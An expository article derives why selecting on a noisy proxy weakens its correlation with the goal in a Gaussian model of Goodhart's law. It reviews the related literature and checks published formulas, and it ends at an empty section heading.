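# Why selecting on a proxy weakens its correlation with the true goal: the Gaussian model of extreme selection

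## The model: a goal, a noisy proxy and a cut-off

Selection on a proxy means choosing cases by a quantity one can measure because the quantity one wants can't be measured directly. Universities choose students by test scores, and funders judge scientists by citation counts. A proxy may correlate well with the goal across a whole population and still poorly predict the differences among the few cases at the top. This follows from elementary statistics and is the simplest mathematical case of what economists and computer scientists call Goodhart's law.

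Suppose a university has 100,000 applicants for 1,000 places. It wants to admit the applicants who would do best in their degrees, but nobody can observe that in advance, so it sets a test and admits the top 1% by score. Across all 100,000 applicants, test scores correlate strongly with later performance. If the university then uses the same scores to rank the 1,000 admitted applicants, perhaps for scholarships, they will be a less reliable guide. All the admitted applicants scored very high, and luck on the day accounts for a larger share of the remaining differences between their scores. The correlation between score and performance is therefore lower among them than in the full pool, and it shrinks toward zero as the university becomes more selective.

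### Goodhart's law and its forms

The British economist Charles Goodhart coined Goodhart's law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. In the early 1970s central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He recounts this history in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) and calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The original text is in Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*.

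The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which is about the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) notes that she followed an earlier discussion by Keith Hoskin.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines four forms of the law. The relevant one here is *regressional Goodhart*, in which selecting for an imperfect proxy unavoidably also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. In the extremal form, selection pushes cases into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. In the causal form, the person in charge intervenes and so breaks the link between measure and goal. In the adversarial form, other people with goals of their own exploit the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional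 form the most fundamental because it affects every inexact measure.

### Some statistical terms

The *mean* of a quantity is its average over a population. The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, and the *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the quantity.

A *normal* or *Gaussian* distribution is a bell curve determined entirely by its mean and standard deviation. Values cluster symmetrically around the mean, with about 68% within one standard deviation and about 95% within two. Values further out quickly become rare. Roughly one in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above the mean, and roughly one in 32,000 lies more than four above it.

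*Covariance* measures whether two quantities move together. For each applicant, the score's difference from the average score is multiplied by later performance's difference from average performance, and the covariance is the mean of these products. It is positive if high values of one quantity tend to go with high values of the other. Its size depends on the units, so statisticians divide it by both standard deviations to get the *correlation*, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1 all cases lie on a rising straight line, and at 0 there is no linear relationship.

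Two quantities are *independent* if knowing one does not help in guessing the other; their covariance is then zero. A *conditional expectation* is a mean within a subgroup, so E[G | M ≥ m] is the mean of G among cases where M is at least m.

### Goal plus noise

Call the goal G and the proxy M. The model is one line:

M = G + ξ

The noise, ξ (xi), is whatever makes the proxy differ from the goal. In the admissions case, G is how well an applicant would do in the degree, M is the test score, and ξ is the net effect of lucky guesses, a bad night's sleep and everything else that affects the score but not G.

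*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines this equation for several kinds of noise. In the Gaussian version, G and ξ are independent and normally distributed. G has mean 0 and variance 1, which is a choice of units, so an applicant with G = 2 is two standard deviations better than average. The noise can also be given mean 0 because raising every score by the same amount would not change the ranking or any correlation.

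A single number, the noise-to-signal ratio ε (epsilon), then describes the quality of the proxy. It is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the goal. Since the goal has standard deviation 1, the variance of the noise is ε².

The correlation ρ (rho) between M and G in the whole population follows in a few steps.

1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so Var(M) = Var(G) + Var(ξ) = 1 + ε².
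2. The covariance of G with M is its covariance with itself plus its covariance with the noise: Cov(G, M) = Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ) = 1 + 0 = 1.
3. Dividing by the two standard deviations, 1 and √(1 + ε²), gives ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²).

Turned round, the formula is ε = √(1/ρ² − 1). With no noise the correlation is 1, and it declines as the noise grows.

The examples throughout use two proxies. The very good one has ρ = 0.9, which requires ε ≈ 0.48, so the noise's standard deviation is about half the goal's. The mediocre one has ρ = 0.5, which requires ε = √3 ≈ 1.73, so the noise varies more than the goal. The square of the correlation is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the goal, which is 81% for the very good proxy and 25% for the mediocre one.

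The equation also applies to real test scores, which do not come in units of later performance, if score and performance jointly follow a normal distribution with a positive correlation ρ. Expressing the score in standard deviations from its mean and dividing it by ρ gives G plus a noise term that is independent of G. This rescaling changes neither the ranking of the applicants nor the correlation.

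### The cut-off

The office keeps every applicant whose proxy reaches a cut-off m. The selected fraction α (alpha) is the share of the population kept, which is 0.01 in the example. The cut-off is often easier to work with when measured in standard deviations of M above its mean. This standardised cut-off is z = m/√(1 + ε²), or z = ρm. Because M is normal, z depends only on α, not on the quality of the proxy. On a test with mean 500 and standard deviation 100, a 1% admission rate always gives a cut-off near 733.

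| Selected fraction α | Standardised cut-off z | Cut-off m at ρ = 0.9 | Cut-off m at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.42 | 2.56 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.58 | 4.65 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 3.43 | 6.18 |
| one in a million | 4.75 | 5.28 | 9.51 |

The cut-offs m are in units of the goal's standard deviation, and they give a first illustration of regressional Goodhart. With the mediocre proxy, an applicant must reach M = 4.65 to get in. Someone of exactly average promise (G = 0) needs all 4.65 to come from noise, which happens about 4 times in 1,000. Someone with G = 2 needs 2.65 from noise, which happens about 6 times in 100. The test strongly favours the better applicant, but both need a lot of luck to get in, so the admitted group is high in both G and ξ.

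The quantity to watch is the correlation after selection, ρ_α. It has the same definition as ρ, with each ingredient computed among the selected cases only:

ρ_α = Cov(G, M | M ≥ m) / √( Var(G | M ≥ m) · Var(M | M ≥ m) )

With α = 1 nobody drops out and ρ_α is just ρ.

### Why a cut-off can stand for optimisation

An admissions office sorts applicants and applies a cut-off. An engineer who trains a neural network or a manager who improves a plan step by step does not, but they too end up with something whose proxy value is far above that of a typical candidate. Conditioning on M ≥ m captures this outcome without assuming anything about how it was reached, and a higher m represents harder optimisation. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this approach "mechanism agnostic". It also approximates the common practice of drawing candidates at random and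 keeping the one with the highest M, since taking the best of 100 is roughly the same as applying a 1% cut-off.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang start from a large set of "proposals", which may be research papers, strategic plans or the weights of a neural network. Each proposal has a true score G, which may be unknown or take too long to compute, and a measured score M. In machine learning, G might be a model's accuracy on new data and M its accuracy on the data at hand. A probability distribution over the set describes how common each kind of proposal is before selection. Every correlation in the model depends on this starting population. For example, a test that ranks all school leavers well has a different ρ among people who have already passed a first interview.

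Conditioning on the cut-off keeps the cases above it in the same relative proportions as in the starting population. A training procedure may find some kinds of high-scoring solution more easily than others, in which case the model describes it only approximately.

The model's larger omission is behaviour, since nobody in it reacts to the measure. Applicants do not hire coaches in response to the cut-off, because they already have their scores when the office sets it. The relationship between M and G also stays fixed, with the same equation and the same noise distribution for every applicant, from the weakest to the strongest. ρ_α falls only because we compute it over a different group.

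In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart points instead to incentives. Once the authorities set a target, the people they control have a reason to adjust their conduct to meet it, and the authorities may also change their own behaviour to claim success. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, model a prediction rule that learns from clean data, after which people manipulate, at a known cost, the variables it uses. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selection from intervention. In one of their examples, a teacher who drills test technique changes what the scores depend on, and two tests that used to agree will probably agree less afterwards. An office that only picks from existing scores does not change what they depend on. The Gaussian model isolates the loss of correlation that remains even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to the measure, so it cannot explain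 what happened to the monetary targets of the 1970s.

### Where the model comes from

The statistics are old, but the use of them to study Goodhart's law is recent and began in blog posts. Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, asked why the best basketball players are not the tallest and the richest people not the cleverest. One could suppose that too much height or intelligence does harm. Lewis argued that no such story is necessary. A scatter plot of two correlated quantities has roughly the shape of an ellipse, and an ellipse has no sharp corner where both quantities peak together. He added a toy model in which wealth is the sum of two independent normal factors, intelligence and conscientiousness, which is M = G + ξ under other names. (Lewis writes "R-square" for what is in fact the correlation; at a correlation of 0.5, R-square is 0.25.)

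Scott Garrabrant classed this observation as a form of Goodhart's law in 2017, when he listed four mechanisms behind the law and named this one regressional. A year later, Manheim and Garrabrant restated the list more formally. They describe a regulator who cannot see the goal G, so picks a threshold and permits only system states in which the proxy M reaches it. In their simple model of the regressional form, M is G plus normally distributed noise.

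Earlier work had named the effect but had not worked out how it depends on the kind of noise. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa took up that problem in 2023. They kept the goal and the error independent, allowed more general distributions for both, and studied the expected value of the goal as the threshold rises without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead studied the correlation ρ_α as α goes to zero, both for normal noise and for noise with more frequent extremes. Majka and El-Mhamdi then dropped the assumption of independence. They also proposed classifying outcomes by the expected goal as well as the correlation, because a correlation near zero does not by itself show whether selection has lowered the goal's value.

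Work on the model continues. In the 2025 workshop paper *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi raise the question of causality, which a model of pure selection does not address. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the analysis to the limits of optimising general-purpose AI. The most recent study, *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026), keeps the normally distributed value and error but fixes the threshold and varies the noise, to see how the average quality of the selected group changes.

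## Why the correlation shrinks: the exact calculation

The Gaussian model gives the exact correlation after selection, ρ_α. A cut-off on the proxy reduces the proxy's variation among the remaining cases but does not change how the goal depends on the proxy. Variation in the goal that is unrelated to the proxy therefore makes up a larger share of the goal's total variation, so the correlation falls.

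### The proxy on its own

Write σ for the standard deviation of M, so that σ² = 1 + ε² and σ = 1/ρ. Dividing M by σ gives a standard normal variable Z, with mean 0, variance 1 and density

φ(t) = e^(−t²/2) / √(2π)

Among the selected cases (Z ≥ z), Z has density φ(t)/α for t ≥ z and zero for t < z. This is the upper end of the original bell curve, scaled up so that its area is 1.

The mean of Z among the kept cases follows from a convenient property of the normal density: its derivative is −tφ(t). The integral of tφ(t) from z to infinity is therefore just φ(z), and dividing by α gives

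λ(z) = φ(z) / α

Statisticians call this the inverse Mills ratio. For the top 1%, φ(2.33) is about 0.0267 and α is 0.01, so λ is 2.67. On the test with a cut-off of 733, the admitted applicants average about 767.

For the variance one also needs the mean of Z². Integration by parts, with t as one factor and tφ(t) as the other, shows that the integral of t²φ(t) from z to infinity is zφ(z) + α. Dividing by α gives 1 + zλ. Subtracting the square of the mean leaves the variance:

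v(z) = 1 + zλ − λ²

Z had variance 1 before selection, so v is also the fraction of the proxy's variance that remains.

| Selected fraction α | Cut-off z | Mean λ | Remaining variance v | Remaining standard deviation √v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.363 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.75 | 0.169 | 0.41 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 0.097 | 0.31 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 3.37 | 0.068 | 0.26 |
| one in a million | 4.75 | 4.95 | 0.036 | 0.19 |

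Rejecting the lower half of the applicants already removes 64% of the variance in test scores. Among the top 1%, the standard deviation is 31 points instead of 100.

As the cut-off rises, v approaches 1/z². To see why, compare the density at a distance s above the cut-off with the density at the cut-off itself. The ratio is

φ(z + s) / φ(z) = e^(−zs) · e^(−s²/2)

When z is large, the first factor falls almost to zero while s is still small enough that the second factor is close to 1. The distance above the cut-off is therefore approximately exponential, with mean 1/z and variance 1/z².

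A series expansion gives the size of the error. For large z, the share above the cut-off is

α = (φ(z)/z) · (1 − 1/z² + 3/z⁴ − …)

It follows that λ = z + 1/z − 2/z³ + …. When we substitute this into the formula for v, the z² terms and the constants cancel, leaving v = 1/z² − 6/z⁴ + …. The second term matters at any realistic cut-off. For the top 1%, 1/z² is 0.185, nearly twice the true value of v, 0.097. Even for the top one in a million, 1/z² is 0.044, while the true value is 0.036.

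### Splitting the goal in two

The next step is to write the goal as a part that the proxy predicts and a remainder R:

G = βM + R

Here β (beta) is the regression slope, the expected change in G for one more unit of M. In this model it equals

β = Cov(G, M) / Var(M) = 1/(1 + ε²) = ρ²

The slope is 0.81 for the very good proxy (ρ = 0.9) and 0.25 for the mediocre one (ρ = 0.5).

With this choice of β, the covariance of R and M is Cov(G, M) − β Var(M), which is zero. In general, zero covariance does not guarantee independence. It does here because G and M are both built by adding the same two independent normal variables, and for variables of that kind zero covariance and independence amount to the same thing. The variance of the remainder is what is left of the goal's variance of 1:

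Var(R) = 1 − β² Var(M) = 1 − ρ²

That is 0.19 for the very good proxy and 0.75 for the mediocre one.

The remainder R measures how much better an applicant will do than the score predicts. It equals (ε²G − ξ)/(1 + ε²), so it is large for an able applicant whose score the noise lowered. R differs from the noise ξ, whose distribution changes under selection on M because ξ is part of M.

The cut-off depends only on M, and the remainder R is independent of M, so R has the same distribution among the admitted applicants as in the whole pool. The slope β is also the same. On the test with a standard deviation of 100 points, at ρ = 0.9, ten more points predict 0.09 more units of G both among all applicants and among the top 1%, but the scores of the top 1% are closer together.

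Only the slope of G on M has this property. The slope of M on G, the expected change in M per unit of G, is 1 in the full population because M is G plus independent noise. Among the top 1%, it drops to 0.36 at ρ = 0.9 because weaker applicants are admitted only if their noise is high.

### The formula for the correlation

All the ingredients of ρ_α are now available.

1. The variance of the proxy shrinks by the factor v, so Var(M | M ≥ m) = σ²v.
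2. The remainder contributes nothing to the covariance of G with M, so Cov(G, M | M ≥ m) = βσ²v. Since β = 1/σ², this is just v.
3. The variance of the goal is the variance of βM plus the variance of R. The first part was ρ² and shrinks to ρ²v, while the second stays at 1 − ρ². Hence Var(G | M ≥ m) = 1 − ρ² + ρ²v.
4. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, and using 1/σ = ρ, gives

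ρ_α = ρ√v / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²v)

In the full pool, the very good proxy accounts for 0.81 of the goal's variance, leaving a remainder of 0.19. Selecting the top 1% multiplies the proxy's variance by 0.097, so the part it accounts for falls to 0.81 × 0.097 ≈ 0.078, while the remainder stays at 0.19. The proxy now accounts for 0.078 out of 0.268, or 29%, so the correlation among the admitted is √0.29 ≈ 0.54. With the mediocre proxy, the predicted part falls from 0.25 to 0.024 against a remainder of 0.75, and the correlation is 0.18.

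| Selected fraction α | ρ_α when ρ = 0.9 | ρ_α when ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| 1% | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| 0.1% | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| one in a million | 0.36 | 0.11 |

Comparing two randomly chosen applicants also shows the effect. In the full pool, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 141 points, which at ρ = 0.9 corresponds to a predicted difference in G of 1.27. The part of the difference in G that the scores do not predict has a standard deviation of 0.62, so the applicant with the higher score is usually better. For two applicants from the top 1%, the scores typically differ by 44 points and the predicted difference is 0.40. The unpredicted part still has a standard deviation of 0.62, so it often outweighs the predicted difference.

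Dividing the numerator and denominator of the formula by ρ√v gives a shorter version:

ρ_α = 1/√(1 + ε²/v)

The correlation in the whole population was 1/√(1 + ε²). Selection therefore has the same effect on the correlation as raising the noise-to-signal ratio from ε to ε/√v. Selecting the top 1% is equivalent to raising the ratio from 0.48 to 1.56 for the very good proxy and from 1.73 to 5.57 for the mediocre proxy.

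In this version, a perfect proxy has ε = 0 and keeps its correlation of 1 at every cut-off. For any other proxy, ρ_α goes to zero as the cut-off rises, because v does, but it stays positive at every finite cut-off. If two proxies select the same fraction, the one with the higher ρ also has the higher ρ_α and loses a smaller share of its correlation. At the top 1%, the mediocre proxy loses about 65% of its correlation and the very good one about 40%. Selection on a very good proxy also reduces the goal's variance among the selected cases, which partly offsets the smaller covariance.

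### Other ways of selecting on the proxy

The calculation uses the normal shape of M only to find v. The same formula holds for any other selection rule that depends on M alone, with v replaced by the ratio of M's variance after selection to its variance before.

Suppose an office admits only applicants whose scores are within 0.55 standard deviations of the average. It keeps about 42% of the pool, and the variance of the scores falls to 0.097 of its former value. This is the same v as for the top 1%, so the correlation also falls from 0.9 to 0.54. The correlation falls because the range of the proxy is narrower, even though nobody in this group has an extreme score. Selecting the very top is one way to narrow that range.

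Selection can also strengthen the correlation. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives the example of a researcher who keeps only the cases where the proxy is more than half a standard deviation above or below its mean. This raises the proxy's standard deviation by about a quarter and increases its correlation with the other variable. By the formula, a correlation of 0.5 would rise to 0.59.

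The chapter states two conditions for this kind of calculation. The average of G must be a linear function of M, and the scatter of G around that line must be equally wide at every value of M. Jointly normal variables always meet both conditions. The formula also holds for any other variables that meet them, though v must then come from the actual distribution of the proxy. If the relationship bends or the scatter widens near the top, the slope or the remainder will differ among the selected cases and the formula will be wrong.

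### The older statistics

Statisticians worked out this result long before anyone applied it to Goodhart's law. Karl Pearson, who was studying evolution, wanted formulas for how natural selection on one organ changes that organ's variability and its correlation with other organs. He published them in 1903 in the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society, as the eleventh of his "Mathematical contributions to the theory of evolution". The mathematician J. W. L. Glaisher refereed the paper and wrote in his report (*Referee's report by James Whitbread Lee Glaisher*, 1902) that Pearson could have treated the mathematics more simply, and that the questions did not really need so much of it.

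*Direct Selection* credits Pearson's 1903 paper with the formula that runs in the opposite direction, from the correlation among selected cases to the correlation in the whole population. In the present notation it is

ρ = ρ_α / √(ρ_α² + v(1 − ρ_α²))

Psychologists use it to correct for what they call range restriction, for example when they have performance data only for the people an employer hired. (The chapter writes u for √v, and its equations for selection on a single variable print 1/u where the correct term is 1/u².)

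Later work dealt with normal variables cut off at fixed points, which statisticians call truncated. Manjunath and Wilhelm survey this work in *Moments Calculation For the Doubly Truncated Multivariate Normal Density* (2012). In 1961 Rosenbaum used direct integration to derive the means, variances and covariance of two normal variables when both have a lower cut-off, as when a university sets a minimum score on each of two tests. In the same year Tallis treated any number of variables in *The Moment Generating Function of the Truncated Multi-Normal Distribution*. A moment generating function is a single function whose derivatives give the mean, the mean square and so on, so Tallis could obtain all the formulas by differentiating it. He applied some of them to statistical genetics.

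The selection problem has a cut-off on only one variable, which is the limiting case where the other cut-off goes to minus infinity. Arismendi (2013) notes that Rao and colleagues studied the sample correlation of two normal variables in this case. He adds that researchers published results for two variables after Birnbaum and Meyer had treated the general case, and infers that the earlier work was not widely known.

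Manjunath and Wilhelm reproduce a general formula for cut-offs on only some of the variables, taken from a textbook by Johnson and Kotz. For two variables it is short. Let V be the variance of the cut variable before selection, U its variance afterwards, and C its original covariance with the other variable. After selection,

- the covariance is C · U/V;
- the variance of the other variable is its old variance, minus C²/V, plus C²U/V².

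If we set V = σ², U = σ²v, C = 1 and the old variance of G to 1, the new covariance is v and the new variance of G is 1 − ρ² + ρ²v, as in the derivation above.

We can check this against one of their numerical examples, in which the first variable has variance 1.1, the second has variance 2, and the covariance is 1.2. Keeping only the cases in which the first variable lies between −1 and 0.5 reduces its variance to 0.174, the covariance to 0.190 and the variance of the second variable to 0.898. The slope is 1.09 both before selection (1.2/1.1) and after it (0.190/0.174), and the variance of the remainder stays at 0.69, but the correlation falls from 0.81 to 0.48.

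They also prove a version of this invariance for any number of variables. The covariance matrix is the table of all the variances and covariances. Selection doesn't change any entry of its inverse that involves at least one uncut variable. With two variables, those entries are equivalent to the slope and the variance of the remainder.

### The longer route of El-Mhamdi and Hoang

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive the limit of ρ_α without splitting the goal. In an appendix, they write every mean, variance and covariance among the selected cases as an integral over the region where G + ξ ≥ m, then approximate these integrals for large m. The proof takes six lemmas (5 to 10). The formula above holds at every cut-off, not only in the limit.

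Lemma 5 approximates the area under the tail of a normal curve. It is the series for α given earlier, written for a variable with standard deviation σ:

∫ₘ^∞ e^(−t²/2σ²) dt = (σ²/m) · e^(−m²/2σ²) · (1 − σ²/m² + 3σ⁴/m⁴ + …)

Lemma 6 does the same with t² inside the integral. Integration by parts reduces it to Lemma 5, and the result is

∫ₘ^∞ t² e^(−t²/2σ²) dt = mσ² · e^(−m²/2σ²) · (1 + σ²/m² − σ⁴/m⁴ + …)

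Lemma 7 is the hard one. It concerns two independent normal variables x and y with variances δ² and κ², where δ² + κ² = σ², and estimates the integral of x² over the region x + y ≥ m. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the variables u and v.) The proof has four steps:

1. Divide the range of y at a point m/γ, where γ lies between 1 and σ/κ. Values of y beyond that point are so rare that their contribution is negligible.
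2. For smaller y, the other variable must exceed m − y, which is large whenever m is large. Lemma 6 therefore applies to the inner integral over x.
3. Combine the two exponents by completing the square. This gives a fixed factor e^(−m²/2σ²) and a normal curve in y centred on κ²m/σ².
4. Expand the remaining powers of m − y around that centre. The odd terms cancel by symmetry, up to a negligible error, and the even ones give the corrections.

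Splitting x in the way G was split above shortens all this to one line. The part of x that x + y predicts is (δ²/σ²)(x + y), and the remainder has variance δ²κ²/σ². The mean of x² among the selected cases is therefore exactly

(δ⁴/σ²)(1 + zλ) + δ²κ²/σ²

Inserting the series for λ and multiplying by the integral's normalising constant reproduces Lemma 7.

Lemma 8 applies Lemma 5 to the proxy to obtain the selected fraction α. El-Mhamdi and Hoang then define a quantity Δ (delta), which is 1 + σ²/m² − 2σ⁴/m⁴ + … for large m. It equals λ(z)/z, the mean of the selected proxies divided by the cut-off. Lemma 9 uses it to state the averages among the selected cases:

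- the mean of G is mΔ/σ²;
- the mean of ξ is ε²mΔ/σ²;
- the mean of the product Gξ is ε²m²Δ/σ⁴.

These three are exact. The means of G² and ξ² come from Lemma 7 and are approximate.

Lemma 10 subtracts products of means to get the variances and covariances. The largest terms cancel in this subtraction, so the results depend on small corrections, which is why the earlier lemmas keep so many terms. For example, the mean of G² and the square of the mean of G both grow like m²/σ⁴, but their difference, the variance of G, stays close to ε²/σ². The next table compares the exact expressions from the split with the leading terms of Lemma 10.

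| Among the selected cases | Exact value | Leading terms in Lemma 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Var(M) | σ²v | σ⁴/m² |
| Cov(M, G) | v | σ²/m² |
| Var(G) | ε²/σ² + v/σ² | ε²/σ² + 1/m² |
| Var(ξ) | ε²/σ² + ε⁴v/σ² | ε²/σ² + ε⁴/m² |

The limiting value of v is 1/z² = σ²/m², since z = m/σ. Substituting it into each exact expression gives the entry in the right column. Lemma 10 also contains the covariance of G and ξ, which is negative at high cut-offs.

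The preprint has three misprints, none of which affects the final result. The last term in Lemma 8 should be 3σ⁴/m⁴, not 3σ²/m⁴. The completed square in the proof of Lemma 7 should end in m²/(2σ²), and the integral in the proof of Lemma 9 should be positive.

From Lemma 10 the limit follows in one step. The covariance σ²/m² divided by the two standard deviations, which approach ε/σ and σ²/m, gives

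ρ_α ≈ σ/(εm)

The exact formula also gives approximately σ/(εm), because when v is small, 1/√(1 + ε²/v) is close to √v/ε, and √v is close to σ/m. Majka and El-Mhamdi's theorem for Gaussian goals and noise, which allows the two to be correlated, reduces to the same expression when that correlation is zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang then express m in terms of α, which turns the limit into a rate.

For normal variables, the split is shorter than the integrals and gives more information, but the integrals do not require the remainder R to be independent of M. With other kinds of noise, one can still choose β so that R and M have zero covariance, but R may depend on M in other ways, and selection can then change both the slope and the remainder. El-Mhamdi and Hoang start from the same integrals when they analyze exponential and power-law noise.

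## How slowly the correlation falls

The exact formula gives the correlation after selection at any cut-off but does not make its rate of decline easy to see. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state the rate in their Theorem 2:

ρ_α ~ 1 / ( ε √( 2 ln(1/α) − ln ln(1/α²) − ln 2π ) )

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as α approaches zero.

### Deriving the theorem

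The first step is almost done. At high cut-offs ρ_α is close to σ/(εm), and the cut-off m equals σz, so

ρ_α ~ 1/(εz)

The second step replaces z, the standardised cut-off, with an expression in α.

1. At high cut-offs, the series for α reduces to its leading term, φ(z)/z.
2. Taking logarithms of α ≈ φ(z)/z, doubling and rearranging gives z² ≈ 2 ln(1/α) − ln z² − ln 2π.
3. This still has z on both sides. The first term on the right is by far the largest when α is tiny, so z² is roughly 2 ln(1/α), which is the same as ln(1/α²). Putting this rough value into ln z² gives z ≈ √( 2 ln(1/α) − ln ln(1/α²) − ln 2π ).

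For the top 1%, the three terms are 9.21, 2.22 and 1.84. Subtracting the second and third from the first gives 5.15, whose square root is 2.27. The true cut-off is 2.33.

| Selected fraction α | Exact z | First term only, √(2 ln(1/α)) | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 2.15 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 3.03 | 2.27 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 3.72 | 3.06 |
| one in a million | 4.75 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
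| one in a trillion | 7.03 | 7.43 | 7.03 |

The conversion is accurate when α is about 1% or less. It fails for weak selection, and at α = 50% the number under the root is negative.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's theorem for correlated goal and noise, rewritten in terms of the initial correlation ρ, again gives 1/(εz), where ε is now √(1/ρ² − 1). Correlation between the goal and the noise therefore affects the rate only by changing ρ.

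### Why the decline is slow

In Theorem 2, α is inside a logarithm and the logarithm is inside a square root, and both functions grow very slowly. Halving 1/(εz) requires doubling the cut-off z. The tail of a normal curve shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2), so doubling z quadruples the exponent and reduces the selected fraction from α to about α⁴. An office that already takes one in a million would have to take about one in 10²⁴. At ρ = 0.9, the exact correlation falls from 0.36 to 0.19 between these two fractions.

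The exact formula also shows how much selection it takes to reach a given correlation. For the very good proxy (ρ = 0.9):

- The correlation halves to 0.45 at z = 3.39, when the office keeps about 1 in 2,900.
- It halves again, to 0.225, at z = 8.61, or about 1 in 3 × 10¹⁷.
- It reaches 0.1 at z = 20.4, or about 1 in 10⁹².

No real population is large enough for the last two. El-Mhamdi and Hoang accordingly call the normal case a "very weak Goodhart's law".

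This description fits extreme selection better than ordinary selection. A large employer or a national examination can select the top 1 in 2,900, where the very good proxy has lost half its correlation. The decline becomes slow only after that. The correlation drops from 0.36 at one in a million to 0.27 at one in a trillion.

### How accurate the formula is

Theorem 2's formula is correct in the limit but may be far off at the fractions people use. For ρ = 0.9, it overestimates the correlation at every fraction in the table below. The last column uses only the first term under the root.

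| Selected fraction α | Exact ρ_α | Theorem 2 | First term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.65 | 1.85 | 0.96 |
| 1% | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| 0.1% | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| one in a million | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| one in a billion | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| one in a trillion | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

If Theorem 2 is read as an ordinary equation, it gives a correlation of 0.91 at the top 1%, where the true value is 0.54. A value of 0.91 would mean that selection had not weakened the correlation. Converting α to z accounts for little of the error, because 1/(εz) with the exact cut-off of 2.33 still gives 0.89. The equation also implies that the correlation halves at about 1 in 480,000 instead of 1 in 2,900.

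The approximate formula is less accurate for better proxies. For ρ = 0.99 at the top 1%, it gives 3.09, which is impossible for a correlation, while the exact value is 0.91. The exact formula is ρ_α = 1/√(1 + ε²/v). The approximation drops the 1 under the root, which is harmless only when ε²/v is much larger than 1. When ε is very small, that requires an extremely small v. At ρ = 0.99, the approximation exceeds 1 until the cut-off reaches z = 7, which selects roughly the top one in a trillion.

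The second source of error is the replacement of v by 1/z², which is too large. Using the next term of the series for v, we can combine the two errors into one estimate. The value 1/(εz) is too high by a proportion of roughly

(3 + 1/(2ε²)) / z²

The error thus depends on the quality of the proxy as well as on the cut-off. For Theorem 2 to be within 10% of the exact correlation, the cut-off must be at least

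- z ≈ 5.4 for ρ = 0.5, about 1 in 30 million;
- z ≈ 7 for ρ = 0.9, close to one in a trillion;
- z ≈ 16 for ρ = 0.99, about 1 in 10⁵⁸.

The cruder formula 1/(ε√(2 ln(1/α))) is more accurate at every fraction in the table, because leaving out the two smaller terms makes z too large, which partly cancels the other errors. For ρ = 0.5, the cruder formula gives 0.19 at the top 1% and 0.110 at the top one in a million; the exact values are 0.18 and 0.108. It is the better choice for a rough estimate, but with a table of the normal distribution, calculating λ, v and the exact correlation takes little more effort.

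### The limit exp(−1/(2ε²))

El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude from the theorem that "we are essentially fine" as long as α is above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), by which they mean that the goal and proxy are positively correlated within the top α. They do not derive this limit separately, but it is the fraction at which 2 ln(1/α) equals 1/ε². The cruder formula gives a correlation of exactly 1 at that fraction and gives possible values only below it.

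| Initial correlation ρ | Limit for α | Exact ρ_α at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 12% | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | about 1 in 50 billion | 0.71 |

For a nearly perfect proxy, the rule's limit is the point where the proxy accounts for half of the goal's variance among the selected cases. At that point z is close to 1/ε, so the remaining variance v is close to ε², and the exact formula gives a correlation of 1/√(1 + 1) ≈ 0.71. When a larger fraction is selected, the proxy accounts for more than half of the variance.

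In the Gaussian model, however, the correlation is positive at every cut-off, so the rule does not work as a boundary for positive correlation. Under the rule, an office using the mediocre proxy (ρ = 0.5) could reject only the bottom 15% of applicants, but the correlation declines smoothly through that point. A user who needs a minimum correlation among the selected cases can choose that minimum and solve the exact formula for α.

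The limit is also very sensitive to ρ. It is 27% at ρ = 0.85 and 1% at ρ = 0.95, so a modest error in estimating the initial correlation changes the limit by a factor of almost thirty. Estimating ρ requires observing the goal in a sample of the unselected population, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that the goal is often unknown in practice. They also give much stricter limits for heavy-tailed noise.

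*Take Goodhart Seriously* objects more broadly to any safe limit, arguing that without a mathematical description of the gap between proxy and goal, nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation becomes harmful. This objection does not apply if we know that goal and noise are independent and normal, because the correlation then never turns negative. But a high correlation in ordinary cases is not enough to establish that they are.

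### Detecting a small correlation

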